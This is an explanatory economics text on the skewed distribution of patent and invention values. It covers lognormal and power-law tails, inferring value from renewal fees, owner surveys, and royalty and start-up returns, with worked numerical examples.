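# The heavy-tailed value of inventions and patents

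## What is being measured when an invention is valued

Most inventions earn their owners little or nothing, and a small minority account for most of the total value. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Economists have studied the pattern since the 1950s, chiefly through patents, because patent offices keep long public records and because owners show what they think a patent is worth when they pay fees to keep it, license it, sell it or let it lapse. The pattern affects whether a large portfolio of research projects brings a predictable return, which matters to anyone who funds research. It also affects forecasts of technology, because a few large advances might matter more than all the small ones together.

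### Patents and inventions

A patent is an exclusive right that a government office grants for a new product or process. The owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date and only in the country or region where the grant applies, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In exchange, the applicant must publish a description from which a person of ordinary skill could reproduce the invention. Offices charge a renewal fee, generally once a year, and the patent lapses if the owner stops paying.

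The standard for granting a patent is fairly low. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, likened the novelty requirement to that of scientific journals and estimated that roughly two in three American applications were eventually granted. According to WIPO, most patents cover improvements to existing inventions, such as a cheaper second generation of a product.

Patents and inventions also do not match one to one. Some inventors never apply for a patent, a single laptop can contain hundreds of inventions, and a company may protect one invention with several patents. *The functions of patents in our societies* (Gambardella, 2021) reports a survey that asked inventors to value a European patent application together with all the patents technically connected to it. The estimated average was about €10.5 million for the connected set and €4.6 million for each patent in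 it, so the choice of unit changes the estimate by a factor of more than two.

### Four quantities called value

Suppose a small firm invents a better seal for water pumps. With the seal, pumping a cubic metre of water takes 0.40 kilowatt-hours of electricity instead of 0.50. The *technical improvement*, meaning the factor by which an invention raises a performance measure, is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25.

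Over twenty years, utilities around the world fit the seal, or copies of it, to pumps that move 200 billion cubic metres of water. The seals save 20 billion kilowatt-hours, worth €2 billion at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Ignoring the cost of making the seals, that sum is the invention's *social value*, the total benefit to everyone, including users and imitators.

The firm captures only a small part of it. Its profits from the seal come to €40 million, which is the *private value of the invention*. The firm would have earned most of that without a patent, because rivals needed years to learn how to mould the material. The legal right to exclude them added €4 million, which is the *private value of the patent right*.

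The question of what the seal is worth therefore has four correct answers: €4 million, €40 million, €2 billion and a 25 percent gain. These measures also do not rise and fall together from one invention to the next. If the same seal fitted only garden pond pumps, which move a ten-thousandth as much water, the technical improvement would still be 25 percent, but the social value would be €200,000.

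Griliches pointed out that anyone who uses patents to judge the success of research cares mainly about the value of the invention, but the available data mostly reflect the value of the patent right. The two can differ widely. Schankerman (1998), in *How valuable is patent protection?*, studied French patents and concluded that patent protection was a significant but not the major source of the private return to research and development.

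Mixing the value of an invention with the value of its patent produces apparent contradictions. Gambardella compares a survey of inventors, which put the median European patent at about €400,000, with a stock-market study by Kogan and colleagues, which put the median patent of American firms at $3.2 million in 1982 dollars. Part of the gap may come from the sample, since the American study covers only listed companies. Gambardella also suggests that share prices may respond to the value of the invention, while the survey measured the value of the patent right by asking for the lowest price at which the owner would sell it to a close competitor.

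### Why the average misleads

Suppose ten patents are worth, in thousands of euros, 10,000, 900, 400, 200, 120, 80, 50, 30, 15 and 5. They total €11.8 million, an average of €1.18 million each. Nine of the ten are worth less than that average, and the top patent is worth more than eight times as much. The median, the value halfway down the list, is €100,000, which is far closer to what an ordinary patent in the group is worth. If the owner sells the top patent, the average of the rest drops to €200,000, while the median falls only to €80,000.

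A convenient summary of such a list is the *top-tenth share*, the share of total value held by the most valuable 10 percent of cases. Here the top tenth is a single patent, which accounts for 85 percent of the total value.

In 1957 Barkev Sanders and his associates surveyed the owners of a random sample of American patents. Among the patents in current use on which owners reported a gain, the mean gain was $577,000 and the median about $25,000, according to Griliches. In *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, Scherer (1998) says one reason to study this kind of skew is that it makes hedging risk through a portfolio difficult. Two companies with a hundred patents each can end up with very different total values because one of them happens to own a single very valuable patent.

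### Lognormal distributions and power-law tails

For many quantities, such as height, the average describes the typical case. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports that the tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if very large values become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution, where each equal step upward cuts the number of remaining cases by the same factor. If half of all patents exceeded €1 million and the number halved with every further million, one patent in a thousand would exceed €10 million and only one in a million would exceed €20 million. High-value patents become rare far more slowly than that, and there are two rival mathematical descriptions of the decline.

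A quantity has a *lognormal distribution* if its logarithm follows the bell curve. Write μ for the mean of the natural logarithm and σ (sigma) for its standard deviation. Then:

- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)
- mode, the most common value = e^(μ − σ²)

The parameter μ sets the scale, and σ determines the inequality. With σ = 2, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of value multiplies the value by e², or about 7.4. The mean is also 7.4 times the median, and 84 percent of cases lie below the mean. For the survey behind the €400,000 median, Gambardella reports an estimated mean of about €3.1 million and a mode of about €6,000, which correspond to a σ of about 2.0. The researchers calculated those figures by assuming a lognormal distribution, so the figures illustrate the formulas but cannot be used to test them.

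A distribution has a *power-law tail*, also called a Pareto tail, if above some minimum value x_min the share of cases larger than x is

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α).

The exponent α is the *tail index*, and the lower it is, the heavier the tail. With α = 2, raising the value threshold tenfold leaves a hundredth of the cases above it. With α = 1 it leaves a tenth, and with α = 0.5 almost a third. Sources differ in which exponent they report. Newman and *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) use the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail index, so their typical range of 2 to 3 corresponds to a tail index of 1 to 2.

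For a lognormal, the top-tenth share is Φ(σ − 1.28), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For a power law with α above 1, it is 0.1^((α − 1)/α), which follows from a formula Newman derives for the distribution of wealth.

| Lognormal, σ | Top-tenth share | Power law, α | Top-tenth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 3 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 2 | 32% |
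| 2 | 76% | 1.5 | 46% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 1.13 | 77% |
| 3 | 96% | 1 or less | approaches 100% as cases accumulate |

The power-law figures assume that the law holds for every case, not just the largest, which is rarely true of real data. Even so, they show why a top-tenth share cannot settle which form is right. A lognormal with σ = 2 and a power law with α = 1.13 both give the top tenth about three quarters of the total, but the most valuable thousandth of cases hold about 14 percent of the total under the lognormal and about 45 percent under the power law. Estimating how likely an extreme outlier is requires knowing the shape of the far tail, which the top-tenth share does not reveal.

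### When the average never settles

At a tail index α of 1 or below, the mean of a power law is infinite. Any actual list of patents still has a finite average, but, as Newman explains, that average does not predict the average of the next list. The largest of n cases is roughly the value that one case in n exceeds, which is x_min × n^(1/α). With α = 0.5, that is n² times the minimum, so the best of 100 patents would be worth about 10,000 times the minimum, and the best of 10,000 about 100 million times the minimum. The average would be about a hundred times higher in the larger collection, and as more patents were added it would keep rising in jumps, each time one was far more valuable than the rest.

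Frederic Scherer, an economist who has worked on the question since the 1960s, fitted a power law by eye to the profits in the 1957 survey and in 1965 published a tail index of about 0.5. A power law with an index below 1 has an infinite mean. Griliches concluded that, if the fit were right, the mean of even a large sample would converge to the true mean slowly, if at all. No invention can be worth more than the whole economy, so the real tail must end somewhere, and an infinite mean describes only how averages behave within the range of the data. With an index between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so averages do converge, though slowly. A lognormal has a finite mean and variance however large its σ.

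### Reading a rank plot

The usual way to compare the two forms by eye is a plot of rank against value. The analyst sorts the cases from most to least valuable, gives the top case rank 1, and plots each case with its value on the horizontal axis and its rank on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Rank divided by the number of cases is the share of cases worth at least that much, so the plot traces P(X > x) without any need to group the data into bins. Taking logarithms of the power-law formula gives

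ln(rank) = constant − α ln(x),

a straight line that falls with slope α. A lognormal gives a curve that bends downward and grows steeper as values rise.

Under the power law with α = 1.13, moving from rank 100 to rank 10 among 1,000 cases multiplies the value by about 7.7, and moving from rank 10 to rank 1 multiplies it by about 7.7 again. Under the lognormal with σ = 2, the first move multiplies the value by about 8.1 and the second by only 4.6. The two plots are nearly indistinguishable between ranks 100 and 10 and separate in the top ten points, which depend most on luck.

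A plot that looks straight on logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues generated 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight on such axes. A straight line can also fit well statistically when the data don't follow a power law. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, an overview of statistical methods, includes data on blogs that curve visibly on such a plot and fit a lognormal well, yet a straight line still accounted for 90 percent of the variation. Formal tests have given mixed results for inventions.

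### The questions that follow

Scherer's work on profits was one of several starting points for measuring these tails. Schankerman and Pakes (1985), in *Estimates of the Value of Patent Rights in European Countries*, inferred the value of British, French and German patents from whether their owners kept paying renewal fees. In a 1990 study of CT scanners (X-ray machines that image the body in slices), Manuel Trajtenberg compared the citations that patents received from later patents with the social value of the machines.

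Researchers still disagree about how unequal inventions are, and whether the largest values follow a lognormal or a power law. Either way, a handful of inventions could hold most of the value even as the cost and speed of many technologies improve along smooth curves, because those curves track technical improvement, while most of the evidence on inequality is about money. The distinction between technical improvement and monetary value also matters for artificial intelligence, where the open question is whether a single insight could raise performance by far more than any of the thousands of ordinary ones before it.

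## Inferring patent values from renewal fees

Owners seldom sell patents, so most patents never have a market price. Renewal fees offer a substitute, because nearly every owner must decide several times over a patent's life whether to pay for more protection or let the patent lapse. Each decision shows whether further protection is worth at least the fee to the owner.

Pakes and Simpson (1989) report in *Patent Renewal Data* that in most developed countries every patent owner faces the same renewal fee schedule. The United States introduced these fees only in the early 1980s, collects them three times in a patent's life instead of every year, and charges small businesses less.

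The owner weighs the fee against the private value of the patent right. A firm that could sell its pump seal just as profitably without a patent has no reason to renew, however good the seal is.

### The renewal rule

Suppose a patent earns its owner a return r₀ in the year of application, and each year it keeps a fraction d of the previous year's return as rivals catch up and the technology ages. At age a the return is r₀ × d^a. If the fee at that age is c_a, and fees never fall as patents get older, the owner renews as long as

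r₀ × d^a ≥ c_a, which is the same as r₀ ≥ c_a / d^a.

The smallest initial return that justifies renewal at age a is c_a / d^a. This threshold rises every year because the fee goes up while the return goes down. The share of a cohort (all the patents from one application year) that owners renew at age a therefore equals the share with an initial return above the threshold.

Take a cohort of 1,000 patents that keep 80 percent of their return each year, and look at four of the annual payments:

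| Age | Fee | Initial return needed to justify renewal | Patents renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €100 | €305 | 720 |
| 10 | €300 | €2,800 | 360 |
| 15 | €700 | €19,900 | 120 |
| 19 | €1,200 | €83,300 | 40 |

At age 10, for example, a patent keeps 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its initial return, so that return must have been about €2,800 a year to cover a €300 fee. In the table, 280 patents started below €305 a year, 360 between €305 and €2,800, 240 between €2,800 and €19,900, 80 between €19,900 and €83,300, and 40 above €83,300. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a patent held to full term brings in about 3.7 times its initial return before fees, so the least valuable of those 40 is worth roughly €300,000.

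### Fitting a distribution through the points

Four points don't make a distribution, so the researcher has to assume a functional form. If initial returns are lognormal with parameters μ and σ, the rule becomes

Φ⁻¹(share lapsed by age a) = (ln c_a − a ln d − μ) / σ,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. This is close to an ordinary regression. The effect of the log fee gives 1/σ, and the effect of age, with the fee held constant, gives the decay rate. In the cohort above, μ = 7.1 and σ = 2.4 reproduce all four renewal shares to within half a percentage point.

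Schankerman and Pakes estimated a version of this equation on nearly all patents from the United Kingdom, France and Germany after 1950. British and French owners had given up more than half of their patents by age eight and kept only a quarter past age thirteen, although the fees were modest. When the researchers let average value differ between cohorts, they estimated σ at 1.56 for the United Kingdom, 1.93 for France and 1.43 for Germany. By the lognormal formula in the previous section, the top tenth of patents would hold 61, 74 and 56 percent of initial returns. The French figure depends heavily on letting the average vary, because a single average for all cohorts gave a σ of 2.87, which would raise the top tenth's share to 94 percent.

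The decay rate is just as hard to estimate. Fees rise with age and hardly differ between cohorts, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a higher fee from the effect of age. In the German data, differences between ages accounted for 99 percent of the variation in fees. Every threshold depends on the decay rate. If the patents in the example kept 90 percent of their return each year instead of 80, the same renewals would imply a threshold of €8,900 at age 19 instead of €83,300.

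Schankerman and Pakes also found that when the number of patents rose, their average value often fell. Pakes and Simpson later found the same pattern in Norwegian and Finnish data, so a fall in the number of patents need not mean a proportional fall in their total value.

### Renewal as an option

The simple rule works badly in a patent's first years. Inventors often apply before they know whether an idea will sell, partly because someone else might patent it first. They may then reasonably pay the fee on a patent that earns almost nothing.

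Pakes (1984), in *Patents as Options*, which appeared in its final form in 1986, treated the fee as the price of two things, namely this year's return and the right to decide again next year. The value of a patent at age a with current return r is

V(a, r) = max{0, r + β E[V(a+1, r′)] − c_a}.

Here r′ is next year's return, which the owner does not yet know, E is the average over the returns that might occur, and β is the discount factor, which Pakes set at 0.9. The zero is the value of letting the patent lapse, which is permanent. The researcher solves the problem backwards from the last year, when the owner has no later renewal option to preserve and so renews only if the return covers the fee. The researcher then uses the patent's value in that year to work out its value in the year before, and so on back to the start.

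Suppose a patent has two years left, the fee is €100 now and €120 next year, and the patent earns €20 a year. Under the simple rule, the owner lets it lapse. But if the owner has a one-in-ten chance of finding a use within the year that would earn €2,000, the right to renew next year is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × (2,000 − 120) = €169. The patent is then worth 20 + 169 − 100 = €89 after the fee, so the owner renews it. If no better use turns up, the owner drops the patent a year later.

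At each age, a patent is worth renewing if its return exceeds a minimum. This minimum is below the fee while the option to renew again has value, rises as the patent ages, and equals the fee in the final year.

To estimate the model, Pakes had to specify how returns change. Each year the owner may learn that the idea will never make money, which is less likely the more the patent already earns. Otherwise, the owner either finds a better use, with a return drawn from an exponential distribution, or finds nothing, and the return shrinks by a fixed proportion. The scale of the exponential falls each year, since owners probably try their most promising ideas first. Initial returns are lognormal. No formula gives the model's lapse rates, so Pakes simulated a group of patents for each trial set of parameters and searched for the set that best matched the actual lapses of about 1.07 million French,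 0.98 million British and 0.45 million German patents. The simulated groups were larger in later rounds, with 20,000 patents in the last.

According to the estimates, owners do nearly all their learning about a patent's value in the first few years. In France, about 18 percent of owners found a better use during the first year, and 6 percent discovered that the idea was worthless. Only 3 percent found a better use in the second year, and about 0.1 percent in the third. The average yearly return on French patents still in force rose from $380 at age one to $1,415 at age two (in 1980 dollars), then levelled off and declined. About 9 percent of French patents lapsed at the third age, and more than half of those belonged to owners who had not ruled out a profitable use but no longer thought the chance of finding one was worth the renewal fee.

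A version of the model without learning predicted too few renewals in the early years, too many in the middle and too few at the end. Because early fees were nearly flat, steady decay cannot produce a lapse rate that is low at first and rises sharply soon afterwards. The evidence for learning is weaker in the British data, which begin with renewals at age five and so miss most of the early years.

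### What the estimates show

In Pakes's simulations, the median French patent was worth $534 over its life and the average $5,631. The median and average were $1,517 and $7,357 in the United Kingdom, and $6,253 and $16,169 in Germany. The most valuable tenth of patents accounted for 69 percent of the total value in France, 56 percent in the United Kingdom and 47 percent in Germany. The German distribution looks more equal at least partly because the German records cover only granted patents, and the German office granted about a third of applications. The French and British records include every application, many of them close to worthless.

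Renewals also give a rough idea of the total value of patent rights. Pakes estimated the yearly return, after fees, on all patents in force at 11 to 16 percent of what businesses in the three countries spent on research and development in 1963.

Jean Lanjouw's 1998 study of German patents added the cost of lawsuits, which Pakes had left out. If an owner will not sue, rivals can copy the invention freely and the patent earns nothing, so only owners prepared to go to court have reason to renew. Owners who expect legal bills need a higher return before renewing, so a model that omits those bills underestimates the value of renewed patents.

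Deng (2005), in *Renewal Study of European Patents*, applied Lanjouw's approach to 120,768 patents that the European Patent Office granted on applications from 1980 to 1985. All of them had passed the same examination, and most owners sought protection in Germany, France and the United Kingdom, which removes the mismatch in Pakes's samples. The median values in 1997 dollars were $27,657 in Germany, $12,376 in France and $11,682 in the United Kingdom, compared with Pakes's $9,880, $844 and $2,397. Part of the gap comes from selection. A European application cost about $6,800, which exceeded the value of three quarters of Pakes's French patents. Owners also kept learning about their patents' value for longer, until the patents were about ten years old.

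Using French renewals, Schankerman found that drug and chemical patents had lower average values, less inequality in value and slower decay than mechanical and electronics patents. The low average for drugs is surprising, since Pakes and Simpson report that companies in surveys consistently put drugs at or near the top when asked how much patent protection matters. One possible explanation is that the value of drug patents is concentrated in a few very successful products, which renewal records are poorly suited to detect.

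*Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* (Vigil and Zhang, 2022) collects the share of total value held by the top tenth of patents in several of these studies. The shares are meant for court cases, where an expert may need to divide the price of a portfolio among its patents. The figures for Pakes match his own results. Vigil and Zhang calculated the shares for Schankerman themselves, from a lognormal distribution they fitted to two percentiles he had published. The paper also covers a 2002 study by Barney of about 70,000 American patents issued in 1986, and a 2011 study by Deng that values each group of related patents across ten European countries.

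| Study | Patents | Top-tenth share |
|---|---|---|
| Pakes | France, applications 1951–79 | 69% |
| | United Kingdom, applications 1950–74 | 56% |
| | Germany, grants on applications 1952–72 | 47% |
| Schankerman, reconstructed | France, drugs | 55% |
| | France, chemicals | 61% |
| | France, mechanical | 76% |
| | France, electronics | 80–86% |
| Barney | United States, issued 1986 | 70% |
| Deng, 2005 study | Germany, applications 1980–85 | 59% |
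| | France, applications 1980–85 | 76% |
| | United Kingdom, applications 1980–85 | 74% |
| Deng, 2011 study | Ten countries combined, drugs | 85% |
| | Ten countries combined, electronics | 86% |

The shares run from about half to more than four fifths. Some of the spread comes from the choice of sample and unit. In Deng's 2011 study, for instance, each case combines an invention's patents in all ten countries, and a valuable invention is likely to earn money in more of those countries. The rest comes from differences between the models, so a gap of ten points between two rows is not good evidence that one country or field is more unequal than another.

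Two further studies let a patent's starting value depend on its characteristics. James Bessen's 2008 study of American patents used a constant decay rate and a lognormal initial return that varied with the patent and its owner. Its estimates were well above the earlier ones for European patents. Danish, Ranjan and Sharma (2022), in *Valuation of patents in emerging economies*, followed his approach with 555 Indian patents that companies had applied for between 1999 and 2002. Owners let about 24 percent of them lapse without paying a renewal fee. The average lifetime value was about $388,000 for chemical patents and $774,000 for electrical ones, while the medians were $64,000 and $44,000.

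These averages are strikingly high for a country where the largest yearly fee was about $548. They depend heavily on the estimated decay rate of 0.49 a year, at which a patent keeps about 61 percent of its return from one year to the next. Under the study's formula, a patent renewed at age 19 must have started with a return of about $8 million a year. With the decay rate of 0.24 that an earlier study found for Chinese patents, the starting return would be about $65,000. The researchers also dropped patents still in force, about a quarter of those with complete records, and these probably included many of the most valuable. The Indian estimates are therefore weak evidence about how much the best patents are worth.

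### Above the last fee

The main weakness of the method is that renewal fees are small. In the United States, the last one is due eleven and a half years after grant and is $8,280 for a large company under the patent office's January 2025 schedule. Payment shows that the company values the remaining years of protection at more than $8,280, but not whether it values them at $20,000 or $2 billion.

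In the cohort of 1,000 patents, very different upper tails fit the four renewal shares. The lognormal with σ = 2.4 fits them and implies that about one patent in 12,000 starts with a return above €10 million a year. A second curve follows this lognormal up to the age-15 threshold of €19,900 and then a power law, which needs a tail index of about 0.77 to pass through the last two points. It gives the same renewal shares, but implies that about one patent in 1,000 starts above €10 million. A third curve could have no returns above €100,000 and still fit. A larger cohort would not distinguish between these curves, because it would only measure the same four shares more precisely.

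Schankerman and Pakes acknowledged that because renewal fees are never very large, owners keep some patents for the full term, and the renewal data provide little information about what those patents are worth.

Pakes and Simpson showed that if a patent office could set fees at any level, a researcher could recover the whole distribution of returns, and how returns change from year to year, without assuming any functional form. With the fees that offices actually charge, the same method recovers most of the distribution below the largest fee. Above it, early renewals still carry some information, because an owner who pays for a patent that earns little must expect something better later. But they reveal only the average of the possible future returns, not their distribution. In the two-year example, a one-in-ten chance of earning €2,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning €188,120 both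 make the option worth €169, so the owner would make the same decision at the first renewal. For the patents that start out best, the data give only a lower bound on the average.

The assumed distribution of returns affects the published estimates of the most valuable patents. In Pakes's model, the return from a better use is drawn from an exponential distribution, which does not have a heavy tail, so finding a better use rarely makes a patent hundreds of times more valuable than the rest. The most valuable of his 20,000 simulated French patents was worth about $410,000 in 1997 dollars. In Deng's simulation of 100,000 French patents, where initial returns matter much more and have a σ of 1.96, the most valuable was worth $87 million. Better patents and a larger simulation explain part of the difference, but renewal decisions cannot directly test either figure because no renewal fee was close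 to it.

Deng's study also allows a comparison between countries, since most of the inventions had patents in all three. The most valuable simulated German patent was worth $2.3 million, about a fortieth of the French figure. Deng attributes the differences between countries to their institutions, such as courts and legal costs. That may explain some of the gap, but the French renewal records before 1990 were incomplete, and the French model fit poorly, with squared errors 88 percent as large as those from assuming a constant lapse rate. Its estimates for patents worth far more than the renewal fees should therefore not be trusted.

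### Replies and outside checks

Researchers have several answers, one of which is that they tested the functional form. Schankerman and Pakes tried a Weibull, a Pareto–Lévy (a type of power law) and a lognormal, and the lognormal consistently fitted best. Schankerman got the same result in all four technology fields. This is good evidence about the range of values in which owners actually let patents lapse, but much weaker evidence about the values above it. Direct tests on the largest values, which a later section covers, need a different kind of data.

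Pakes compared his distributions with earlier evidence on patented ideas from studies that had measured profits directly, and called the similarity "quite striking". He cited the 1957 survey of American patent owners and work by Grabowski and Vernon, who found that drug companies depended on an occasional "big winner" to cover their research costs. The comparison supports the claim that a few patents hold much of the value, but it cannot confirm the size of the top values, because the case studies measured profits from inventions, while renewals measure the value of patent rights. Scherer had also fitted the 1957 survey with a power law whose mean is infinite, which is far more unequal than anything in Pakes's model.

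Another answer is that the estimates are meant as lower bounds. Pakes and Simpson point out that an application can deter competitors, or stop someone else from patenting the same thing, even if the owner never pays a renewal fee, and renewal data don't capture that benefit. This makes the estimated average value a lower bound, but it doesn't show how the total is divided among patents, since the missing value could belong mainly to ordinary patents or mainly to the most valuable ones.

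Researchers have also looked for decisions that cost more than a renewal. Lanjouw, Pakes and Putnam (1996), in *How to Count Patents and Value Intellectual Property*, proposed combining the number of years an owner keeps a patent with the number of countries in which the owner seeks protection. Each extra country costs money, so owners of more valuable inventions should file in more of them, and the combined record separates patents that look identical in one country's renewal data. Deng's 2011 study used applications and renewals together. The method raises the highest value that can be inferred, but there is still a limit, since filing everywhere costs a tiny fraction of what a very successful drug patent earns. To observe values in the millions, researchers have had to ask owners for a price or look at actual payments, such as licence income.

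The same limit applies to recent machine-learning tools that learn from renewal records and treat long-lived patents as valuable. These models can use a new patent's text, citations and owner to predict whether the owner will keep paying renewal fees, which may be enough to identify patents that are close to worthless. But a modestly useful patent and a blockbuster have the same label in the training data if both reach full term. A high score therefore predicts that a patent will stay in force, but not whether it is worth a thousand times more than another high-scoring patent.

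## Values reported by owners and income from licences, drugs and start-ups

Researchers can learn little from renewal fees about the most valuable patents, so they have also asked owners to estimate the value of their patents and have added up the money earned from licences, drugs and start-ups.

### Asking owners for a price

Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, collected value estimates from the holders of German patents with 1977 application dates. They included only patents that West German or American owners had kept in force for the full term, which ended in 1995. By then each owner had paid DM 16,075 in renewal fees, according to Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*.

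In the survey, owners gave the lowest price at which they would have sold each patent, had they known how much profit it would bring. They placed each patent in one of five classes, ranging from under DM 40,000 to over DM 5 million, as Vigil and Zhang describe. The top class had no upper limit, so it could not distinguish among the most valuable German patents, but interviews produced more detailed figures for them.

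The price at which an owner would sell a patent can exceed the value inferred from renewal decisions. An owner who lets a patent lapse can no longer exclude rivals but can go on using the invention, while an owner who sells it to a competitor may have to stop. The pump-seal firm from the first section would lose €4 million by letting its patent lapse, but all €40 million of its profits if a rival bought the patent and shut it out. If the buyer were an investor who let the firm carry on for a small royalty, the firm could accept far less than €40 million. Survey answers therefore lie between the private value of the patent right and the private value of the invention, depending on the buyer the respondent had in mind.

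The survey asked owners to value their patents with hindsight. Suppose fifty owners each have an idea with a one-in-fifty chance of earning DM 50 million. Early on, each patent is worth about DM 1 million, but in the survey one is worth DM 50 million and the others nothing. Hindsight values are right for finding out where the profits went, but they exaggerate how much the patents differed when their owners had to decide what to do with them. They also depend on what someone could remember or reconstruct up to 18 years after the application.

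Values reported by owners are also hard to compare when several patents protect one product. If three patents protect a machine, and a competitor who held any one of them could block it, the owner may reasonably report the machine's whole profit as the value of each patent. The reported values then add up to three times what the machine earned. Another owner might divide the profit among the patents and report three middling values.

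The sample also leaves out every patent that lapsed early. The surviving patents are better than average, and not only in their owners' estimates. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* (Harhoff, Narin and colleagues, 1999) found that later patents cited full-term patents significantly more often than lapsed ones. If one patent in ten reaches full term, and the lapsed ones are all worth less, then the top tenth of the survivors is the top hundredth of the original group. The top tenth's share of value among survivors therefore probably understates the inequality among all patents. It is also not directly comparable with the 47 to 69 percent that Pakes estimated from renewals, because his figures included patents that lapsed early.

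### Eight sets of data

Scherer and colleagues compared the German and American survey results with six other data sets, most of them records of actual payments. Two consist of royalties, which licensees pay to use an invention. Harvard University's licensing office supplied its royalty income from 1977 to 1995, and six other research universities supplied theirs from 1991 to 1994. In both data sets, each unit is a bundle of patents that a university licensed together.

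Three more collections follow young technology companies. Venture Economics and Horsley Keogh, which track venture capital, compiled the gains and losses on 1,053 investments that American funds made between 1969 and 1988. The researchers themselves tracked the shares of companies that went public between 1983 and 1986. The last collection, by Henry Grabowski and John Vernon, covers the quasi-rents of new drugs on the American market. A drug's quasi-rents are its sales revenue minus the cost of making and selling it, before subtracting research costs.

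| Data set | What it measures | Cases | Top-tenth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | Owner's lowest selling price | 772 | 88% |
| US-origin patents | Owner's lowest selling price | 222 | 81–85% |
| Harvard licences | Royalties, 1977–95 | 118 | 84% |
| Six universities' licences | Royalties in a single year, 1991–94 | 350–466 | 91.5–93% |
| Venture Economics start-ups | Gain or loss on the investment | 383 | 62% |
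| Horsley Keogh start-ups | Gain or loss on the investment | 670 | 59% |
| Stock-market flotations | Value of shares at the end of 1995 | 110 | 62% |
| Drugs launched in the 1970s | Discounted quasi-rents | 98 | 55% |
| Drugs launched 1980–84 | Discounted quasi-rents | 66 | 48% |

Some of these percentages rely heavily on estimates. Where the researchers had data only by value class, they estimated the top tenth's share by assuming a lognormal distribution. For the American patents, they also had to guess the average value in the open-ended top class, and the range of 81 to 85 percent comes from using $200 million or $250 million.

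The German figure for the top tenth's share of total value also varies between sources. Vigil and Zhang quote 84 percent, instead of 88, from Scherer and Harhoff (2000), *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, which drew on the same survey. The reason for the gap is uncertain, but a different treatment of a single patent could produce it. The German data contain one extreme value of about a billion marks. If one patent held a quarter of the total value, leaving it out would lower the top tenth's share from 88 to 84 percent. The choice between interpolated classes and interview figures could have a similar effect. The four-point gap is small compared with the difference between patents and drugs.

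Licence income is the best check on the surveys, because it does not depend on owners' memory or pride. Twelve of Harvard's 118 bundles brought in 84 percent of the royalties, about the same share as in the surveys. The six universities' figures are even higher, possibly because each covers only one year. In any given year, some bundles earn almost nothing because their products have not yet reached the market or have already left it, even if they earn well over their whole lives. Both collections also leave out inventions that nobody licensed, and including them would raise the top tenth's share further.

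A royalty is only the part of the profit that a licensee passes on, so these figures are a poor measure of an invention's total value. The top-tenth share is unaffected as long as licensees pass on a similar fraction for every bundle. If universities could negotiate better terms for their most promising inventions, royalties would be more unequal than the underlying profits.

Scherer and Harhoff concluded that a public research programme should not count as a failure just because most of its projects fail, since a few successes bring most of the returns.

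### The PatVal survey of inventors

The PatVal-EU survey, funded by the European Commission, was much larger than the German survey of a few hundred old patents, and it covered recent ones. Gambardella, Giuri and Mariani (2005), in *The Value of European Patents*, report that the survey team wrote to the inventors of 27,531 patents from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The European Patent Office had granted all of them, on applications with priority dates from 1993 to 1997. Inventors answered for 9,017 of the patents, about a third, between May 2003 and January 2004.

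The question was modelled on the German one. It asked for the minimum price at which the owner would have sold the patent on the day of the grant, given everything known when the inventor filled in the form. Inventors chose among ten value classes. Gambardella writes in *Patent Value* that the answer can also stand for the market value of a company whose only asset is the patent. If the patent belonged to a group of technically linked patents, a second question asked for the value of the whole group.

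| Reported value | Single patents | Groups of linked patents |
|---|---|---|
| Under €30,000 | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| €30,000–100,000 | 17.4% | 3.6% |
| €100,000–300,000 | 20.7% | 7.3% |
| €300,000–1 million | 21.8% | 12.6% |
| €1–3 million | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| €3–10 million | 9.6% | 19.2% |
| €10–30 million | 3.7% | 15.5% |
| €30–100 million | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| €100–300 million | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| Over €300 million | 0.8% | 6.2% |

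The median reported value falls at the lower end of the €300,000 to €1 million class. *The value of European patents* (Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen, 2008) estimates the mean at more than €3 million. The median is far above those estimated from renewal fees: Deng's three national medians for European patents add up to about $52,000. The difference is partly because the question was about a selling price, and partly because the project deliberately included extra patents that other patents had cited or competitors had formally opposed.

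Inventors may also have overvalued many patents that went unused. Owners had neither used nor licensed about 36 percent of the patents in the sample, yet inventors valued only 8 percent below €30,000. An unused patent can still be worth something if it blocks a rival, and blocking was a common reason for patenting in the same survey.

If every patent were worth only the lowest value in its class, the mean would still be €4.6 million, and half of that would come from the fewer than 70 patents in the top class, above €300 million. The published estimate of the mean is lower, probably because it comes from a fitted lognormal, which gives such high values little probability. A lognormal with a median of €400,000 and a σ of 2.0 puts about one patent in 2,000 above €300 million, while about one in 130 was above it in the inventors' answers.

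The same choice affects the share of total value held by the top tenth of patents. The fitted lognormal implies 76 percent. Using the answers directly, with each patent placed at the middle of its class on a logarithmic scale and the top class at its minimum of €300 million, gives about 87 percent. The second figure is hard to apply to patents in general because the sample deliberately included important patents, but it is close to the German survey's 88 percent.

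### How far to trust the answers

In France, the researchers could check the inventors' answers against those of managers at the companies or institutes that owned the patents. Both sides answered the value question for 354 patents. The two distributions were nearly the same, with quartiles in the same value classes. On a scale from one to ten, the average class was 3.49 for inventors and 3.35 for managers, which corresponds to inventors giving values about 17 percent higher. The gap was widest in large firms, where inventors may know less about what happens to their patents.

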